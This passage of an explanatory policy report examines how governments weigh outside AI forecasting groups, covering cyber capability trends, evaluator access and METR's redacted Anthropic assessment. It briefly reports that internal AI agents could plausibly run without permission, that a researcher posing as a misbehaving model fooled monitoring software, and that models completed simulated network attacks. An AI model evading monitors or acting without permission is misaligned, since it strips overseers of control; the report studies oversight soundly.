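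When UK AISI charted how persuasive models were against the compute used to train them, it used Epoch's compute estimates for companies' closed models. The institute can often test a model before its public release, but testing doesn't reveal how much compute was used to train it.

#### Measuring the length of cyber tasks

UK AISI's closest equivalent to METR's chart tracks cybersecurity tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The Trends Report used METR's method and found that the length of tasks models complete half the time was doubling about every eight months. It called this an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter.

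UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives a fuller account. The institute estimates how long each task would take a human expert, by timing experts on over a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the rest. Each model then attempts the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so that results stay comparable over time. The institute calculates the task length, in human expert time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes.

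| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| UK AISI's fit of METR's data, without Claude Mythos Preview | Software | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| The same, with Claude Mythos Preview | Software | 80% | 4 months | 8 times |

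The first two rows lead to very different projections. Over two years, a doubling time of eight months would raise Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to about two hours, while a doubling time of 4.7 months would raise it to about nine hours.

The November and February estimates may differ partly because they cover different periods, so they don't show that progress nearly doubled in speed over one winter. The February estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models. The November estimate, if it is the one in the Trends Report, uses data starting in early 2023 and so includes a slower early period. METR's doubling time also falls, from about six and a half months to three, when the fit starts in 2024 instead of 2019.

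UK AISI checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is therefore unlikely to be wrong by as much as its gap from eight months, at least for the period it covered.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did far better than either trend predicted, and the tasks were too short to measure their full ability. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once the institute removed the token limit.

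Without the token limit, the success rates were so high that UK AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. The limit is also tight compared with the one for the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. There, the institute allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many.

A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one cyber range, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in six of ten attempts, and a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so the results don't show that it could break into a well-protected company. UK AISI said it was too early to tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

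#### A second source, partly independent

UK AISI supported its own estimate by fitting METR's results in the same way, and got 4.2 months. The two organizations used different tasks, experts and software, so their agreement is stronger evidence than finding the same growth rate in the AI Index and on Our World in Data, which both took it from Epoch.

The two still test many of the same models, and both measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Both have also timed few experts on their longest tasks. If this measure makes recent progress look faster than it is, both could overestimate it.

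People could also mistake the number from UK AISI's fit for one of METR's. METR's own figure for models released since 2024 is about three months, but at a 50% success rate.

### What each side can do

Governments can use legal powers that outside groups such as METR and Epoch lack. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer, and it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

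The Commission could in principle replace Epoch's estimates of training compute with actual figures for every model above 10^25 FLOP on the European market. That would settle questions such as whether GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. But the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, so the public would probably not see the figures. Unless the Commission published totals or ranges, other governments would keep using Epoch's estimates.

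UK AISI works by agreement with the companies, without the powers the Commission has under the AI Act. It has signed research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and companies give it access to models through an API. This lets it send requests to a model, but it often can't retrain the model to see what it would do without its safeguards. The Trends Report warns that, partly for this reason, it may underestimate what models can do.

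Governments can also use secret information. The US order of June 2026 called for a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and UK AISI's interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A government tester can compare a model's abilities with intelligence about the people who might misuse it. But outsiders cannot examine the results, whereas statisticians at Berkeley could recompute METR's time horizons.

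Forecasting groups sometimes see more than governments do because companies give them access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and learned how the companies were using them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without permission on a small scale, but could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation.

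One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. Someone with only API access could not have tried this.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. METR published a report on Anthropic in November. These arrangements give evaluators close access, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit what evaluators see or drop them altogether. OpenAI had already limited what METR could see when it investigated OpenAI's agents.

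If companies hire their own evaluators, the role of government testers is also less clear, an issue that Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, raised with the Associated Press. One answer is that a government can insist on testing a company that refuses to let evaluators in, but so far only the EU has clearly written that power into law.

Governments and outside groups share tools. METR released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of tests, and says at least one government unit uses it. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its testing software. It also used a METR dataset of AI agents' misbehavior to check how reliably monitoring systems detect problems, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Sharing saves money and makes results easier to compare, but a bug in a shared tool would affect everyone who used it.

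### Build, buy or borrow

The usual argument for doing the work inside government is independence. An official body doesn't need donations, and it can ask the questions ministers need answered. But it isn't necessarily independent of the AI industry. Several of UK AISI's leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, since few people learn to test advanced models anywhere else. The UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body, will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. METR, an outside group, has similar ties to the industry, as its founder also worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

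The British government's UK AISI has more secure funding than METR, an outside group. UK AISI has a budget line until 2029–30, while METR asked donors in late 2025 for about $5 million for each of its three main programs in 2026. UK AISI's leadership has been less stable. Jade Leung, who helped establish the institute, gave up her full-time post as its chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 to become its vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute also had an interim director that June.

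Officials who relied on CAISI's published tests to track AI progress over time would have suddenly lost that series in 2026, with no explanation. METR kept publishing through the same months. An outside group can also run out of money or change its priorities, but a change of minister can't immediately stop it from publishing.

The risk of political pressure is the strongest argument against relying only on an in-house body. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that politicians could soften or suppress unwelcome findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Both could happen if the center received more funding but shared its findings only with the White House.

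AI companies can also offer far more than civil service salaries. If a skilled tester costs $250,000 a year including benefits and office costs, CAISI's $10 million budget would pay for 40 testers and no computing. METR wanted $15 million for its three programs, one and a half times CAISI's budget. AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from August 2026, calls the institute the best-funded team of its kind in the world and promises direct lines to the prime minister's office. Such access can partly make up for a lower salary.

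Outside groups often publish results sooner than governments, though they don't always get them sooner. UK AISI had its estimate of 4.7 months in February 2026 but didn't publish it until May, when two models were already ahead of the pace it implied. British ministers could have known the estimate in February, but Parliament, businesses and other governments had to wait or use METR's figures, which had been public since January.

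Governments therefore have the strongest case for doing their own tracking where the tests are dangerous or secret, as with biology and cyber attacks, and where they can use the law to obtain facts that outsiders have to guess. The case is weaker for general trends in software or compute, which METR and Epoch already publish along with their methods. Using outside work on those trends also gives a government a second opinion when its own institute comes under pressure. The UK roughly follows this division, which is close to what Whittlestone and Clark proposed.

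Most governments lack both the money and the access to do this themselves. Few would spend £60 million a year on testing other countries' AI models, and companies have little reason to give dozens of institutes early access. For Australia or Kenya, UK AISI is itself an outside group, which follows its own government's priorities and won't publish some details of its tests.

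## How do officials decide whether these sources are credible?

Officials who can't repeat a measurement have to judge the people who made it and how they worked. Governments wrote guidance on this long before they used work from METR or Epoch AI. They rarely record how they applied it, so the main evidence of what they think of a forecasting group is whether they cite it, hire from it or demand its documents.

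### What the guidance asks

The British government published its guide to analysis, the Aqua Book, in 2015, after mistakes in a rail franchise competition had forced ministers to cancel it. The guide asks for analysis that is repeatable, independent, grounded in reality, objective, open about uncertainty and robust. Analysis is repeatable if someone using the same inputs and assumptions gets the same answer. The guide also asks for checking in proportion to the stakes, so a figure that sets a budget needs more checking than one in a minister's speech.

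In 2002 the European Commission adopted principles for using outside expertise, under which the quality of advice depends on excellence, independence and pluralism. Pluralism is useful because excellent and honest advisers can still all rely on the same source, such as Epoch's database. The AI Act is stricter about its own scientific panel, whose members must be independent of any AI provider. The relevant article leaves unclear whether free computing credits or a company-funded study would disqualify someone.

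Much of the evidence on advanced AI has never been through peer review, so the interim International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio and published in May 2024, lists other signs of a good source. These include original work, a clear account of methods and limitations, a fair discussion of objections, and influence among scientists. Influence is a weak sign in a field where a few dozen people read and cite each other.

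An official can take five criteria from these documents: peer review, open data and methods, independence of funding, track record, and agreement with other sources.

### Peer review and open data

All four forecasting groups publish work that officials quote and no journal or conference has reviewed.

| Group | Work that passed peer review | Work that officials and the press quote without it |
|---|---|---|
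| Epoch AI | 2022 study of training compute; 2024 study of algorithmic efficiency | Model database; *Data Insights*; *AI in 2030* |
| METR | 2025 time-horizon paper; RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 and later updates |
| Forecasting Research Institute | ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems forecast | LEAP survey results |
| AI Futures Project | No scenario | *AI 2027*; *AI 2040* |

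Officials mostly use the right-hand column, for understandable reasons. METR posted its time-horizon paper in March 2025, and by the time a conference accepted it that autumn, the figures for the best models had roughly doubled. The 2025 review also couldn't cover the new tasks and statistical fixes added in 2026.

Open data has done more to expose weaknesses. Nguyen and Fithian could recompute METR's time horizon estimates because METR publishes its results. But METR keeps many of its tasks private, as Epoch does with most FrontierMath problems, because companies could otherwise train their models on the answers. Outsiders can redo the statistics but can't rerun the tests, so the work only partly meets the Aqua Book's repeatability standard.

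Track record is easiest to check for forecasts with dates, and the groups have made some that were too early and others that were too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has expected slower progress on benchmarks than occurred. Estimates of a company's undisclosed compute have almost no track record, because the company rarely publishes the true figure afterward.

### Who pays

METR is funded by donations. It received about $17 million in 2024 through The Audacious Project, a donor collective run by the conference organization TED. METR's *Featured Research* page states that it takes no compensation for its evaluations, but that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens (units of model use). Access probably matters more than the tokens, because METR can replace a donor who withdraws, but only Anthropic can let it test Anthropic's unreleased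 models.

Coefficient Giving has been Epoch AI's main donor and has also funded the Forecasting Research Institute. Unlike METR, Epoch sells work to AI companies. Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, and OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath.

Epoch's worst lapse involved its FrontierMath contract with OpenAI. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, it didn't disclose that OpenAI had funded it, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know. The funding became public in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on it. OpenAI owned the problems and could see all the solutions except for a set of about 50 that Epoch held back. Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch, said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

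Four months later Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%. Part of the gap came from a different model version, more computing per question and a different set of problems, so OpenAI hadn't necessarily misreported anything. But Epoch had published an unflattering result about a customer. An official could reasonably conclude that the contract had compromised Epoch's disclosure but not its measurements.

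### What officials have said about these groups

The bluntest official criticism came in a December 2023 letter to the head of NIST from leaders of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. NIST was planning to fund outside research on AI safety, reportedly including work at RAND. The committee leaders worried that it had not announced a competition or explained how it would judge applicants. They also wrote that the field's findings were often "self-referential" and not improved by responding to expert critics, and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions. They asked NIST to hold the work to the same scientific standards as other federally funded research.

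It was a fair description of much of the field in 2023, when neither METR's task-length paper nor the criticism from Berkeley existed. The complaint about self-reference remains more accurate than the complaint about answering critics, because the groups still use one another's numbers and draw on many of the same donors.

Governments seldom give reasons for choosing someone from this network, but the Commerce Department did when it hired Paul Christiano for its AI Safety Institute, four months after the letter. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said she had selected the institute's leaders because they were the best in their fields. She addressed excellence but not independence or pluralism, which were closer to what Lucas and Lofgren had asked about.

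Other US officials have questioned the funding and motives of AI organizations. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked the attorney general about foreign influence on American AI policy and questioned whether the British organization GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of scaring people to get regulation that would suit it. Neither man disputed a particular figure, so their complaints are a reason to check the data more closely but don't help officials decide whether it is right.

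Officials tend to show that they find a source credible by hiring or citing it. The European AI Office hired METR, and UK AISI adopted METR's method and then tested its own trend against METR's data. A technical body that chooses METR's approach when it could have built something else shows more confidence in it than a ministry that copies a number.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These tests became harder to apply on November 5, 2026, because METR published a finding that day and almost nobody outside Anthropic and METR can see the best evidence for it.

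From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

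METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Several other numbers in the debate measure slightly different things. The table converts each into the number of months it would have taken, at the earlier rate, to make the progress Anthropic would now make in one year.

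| Speed-up | Basis | Months of earlier progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgment | 24 (16 to 36) |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 23 (18 to 34) |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same scores under other analysis choices | 13 to 35 |
| 1.4 | Scores with all developers' models included | 17 |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August figures | 24 |

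The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The most visible number in METR's report therefore depends on an index that Epoch designed and Anthropic calculated.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI has added 80% of the earlier rate, and if the pace has risen only 1.3-fold, AI has added about a quarter of it. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

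Some of the evidence for AI's role is self-reported. The Indian Express writes that in informal Slack polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR had reason to call these reports challenging to interpret, since programmers in its own trial had misjudged their speed.

METR also found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress from accelerating over the next year. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed data, and it warned that it might have missed some.

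### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains at the top that Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, while METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR had sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Faisal's *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (2026), the missing parts include indicators of progress in algorithms, the detailed analysis of bottlenecks, and projections of future models' results.

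Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the material was commercially sensitive and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". The safety argument is plausible, because a list of what speeds up AI research would help anyone trying to go faster. But a company that cared only about its competitors would make the same argument, and outsiders can't tell which motive is behind it without reading the redacted material.

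METR's work was limited by more than the redactions. Anthropic denied a small number of METR's data requests, and the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers who supplied data also did analysis and gave feedback. METR's team had some disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Some reports have already misstated METR's figures. Much of the press wrote "twice as fast as a year ago", though METR's comparison was with an average over 19 months. Faisal's article presents the range of 1.3 to 3 as a warning about future acceleration, but the range described METR's uncertainty about the present rate. A British official who relied on that article would think METR had predicted a further tripling.

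### Weighing a finding that outsiders can't check

Part of METR's finding is disputed. The philosopher Toby Ord read the same scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he put the acceleration at about 1.4. According to Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris responds that the scores were never METR's main reason, only the part that Anthropic had allowed it to share.

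Shlegeris may well be right, but outsiders can't check his answer. Ord could be wrong about the jump, and only someone with the redacted pages could show him why. The chart depends heavily on three unreleased models. Without them, a reader could see one jump at Mythos and ordinary progress otherwise. METR's readers can see the scores but can't run the models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced.

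An official can also ask whether the people vouching for a finding had a reason to want a different one. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress, a threshold at which the company plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring in place. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it called exceeding two "plausible", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR read both versions and said publicly that the public one understated the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that they had plausibly crossed the company's threshold.

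Rodriguez writes that Anthropic then conceded, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had crossed the line, judging by its current pace and what it expected of its next models. A company can face lawsuits over false statements to investors, so the filing deserves more weight than a blog post. But Anthropic is still judging itself, and a faster pace may appeal to some of the investors who read the filing.

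METR had also contradicted Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the same section of the company's February risk report and wrote that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion (METR, 2026). It objected to the staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. This criticism makes METR more credible when it asks the public to accept redacted evidence, because an evaluator that only ever endorsed its host would deserve little trust.

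How much the redacted pages matter depends on the decision. Suppose a government reviews its AI rules every two years and wants the same amount of progress between reviews as before. If progress becomes 1.4 times as fast, it would need to review them about every 17 months, and if progress doubles in speed, every 12. Officials can decide to review sooner in either case without seeing the redacted pages. But if they are deciding whether to halt a training run because progress is about to accelerate sharply, the case depends mainly on the analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic has redacted.

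For that kind of decision, someone in government has to read the full report in confidence, as a medicines regulator reads trial data that a drug company won't publish. The European Commission could demand the report, but British officials have to request it.

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), for more than private reading. She wrote that companies don't yet make structured safety claims that an auditor could verify, and that nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Auditing works when there is a standard to audit against, and in her view a field that has to rely on opaque judgment can't develop one. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgment in the case of its November report.

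### How officials responded

The British Parliament reacted first, through the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee had questioned staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on October 13, and it published its report on November 18. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims and of legal powers to get access to models. The committee had heard that independent evaluators lack guaranteed access, and that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The MPs want a regulator, separate from UK AISI, that can require independent verification and pause risky training.

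On November 27 the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland. He asked for the unredacted report, or the missing material in some other form, and the basis for each redaction by December 4. Asking for the basis of each redaction was sensible because it lets the committee distinguish trade secrets from merely awkward evidence, even if it never sees the text. The committee has little power to compel a company whose papers are in San Francisco to hand them over.

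Andy Burnham, the prime minister, later told MPs that he wanted independent experts to assess how well companies manage the risks of AI. UK AISI, which advises him, said it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. It also warned that on the current path AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. This position is close to METR's but less precise, and it includes no numbers.

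In the United States, the calls to see the full report came from commentators. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A House committee could do so after January 3, when Democrats become the committee chairs.

### Shared funders, shared assumptions

These groups' shared funders and personal ties are a reason to doubt them, even if everyone involved is honest. Coefficient Giving has paid for much of the data (Epoch), the forecasts (the Forecasting Research Institute) and the fellows who explain both to senators. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its main donors, was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Cotra worked at the grant-maker before joining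 METR. People who share funders and friends are likely to find the same questions interesting, find the same answers plausible and stop checking at the same point.

Kevin Bass (2026), a critic who posts on X, made the financial version of the argument in September. He estimated that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation held more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic stock, up from $500 million early in 2025, and concluded that METR can't risk harming the company because its funders' wealth depends on it. He has not shown that Anthropic pays METR, and his statement that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" contradicts METR's account of its funding. But a donor's fortune may still depend on the company under review, which would be a conflict of interest even if his figures were off by half.

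But Bass's argument is also flawed, because it can explain away any finding and so doesn't help in judging a particular one. If METR reports that Anthropic's AI is advancing alarmingly fast, he can call it hype for the stock, and if METR reports that the risks are low, he can call it protection for the company.

Defenders of these groups can point to findings that are hard to explain by loyalty to AI companies. METR published a trial in which AI slowed programmers down, and said publicly that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its work. Epoch scored OpenAI's o3 lower than OpenAI had. METR, Epoch and the Forecasting Research Institute have all revised published figures or reports after they or their critics found mistakes. Anyone who doubts Epoch's growth rate can download its database and fit their own trend line. The alternative sources are also poor. Companies have a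 larger stake in the results, and UK AISI, the best-equipped government tester, has its own ties to the labs and withholds the names of models it tests.

This defense is strong for Epoch's compute database and METR's public time horizons, because skeptics can check them for errors. It is much weaker for the Anthropic assessment, because the defense relies first on published data, and most of that data is missing. METR's record and Anthropic's concession are still good reasons to believe that progress has accelerated, but they give little basis for choosing between 1.4 and two.

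The terms of access can change that balance. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms Apollo published. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Officials still won't see the evidence, but they can learn that OpenAI declined to confirm it.
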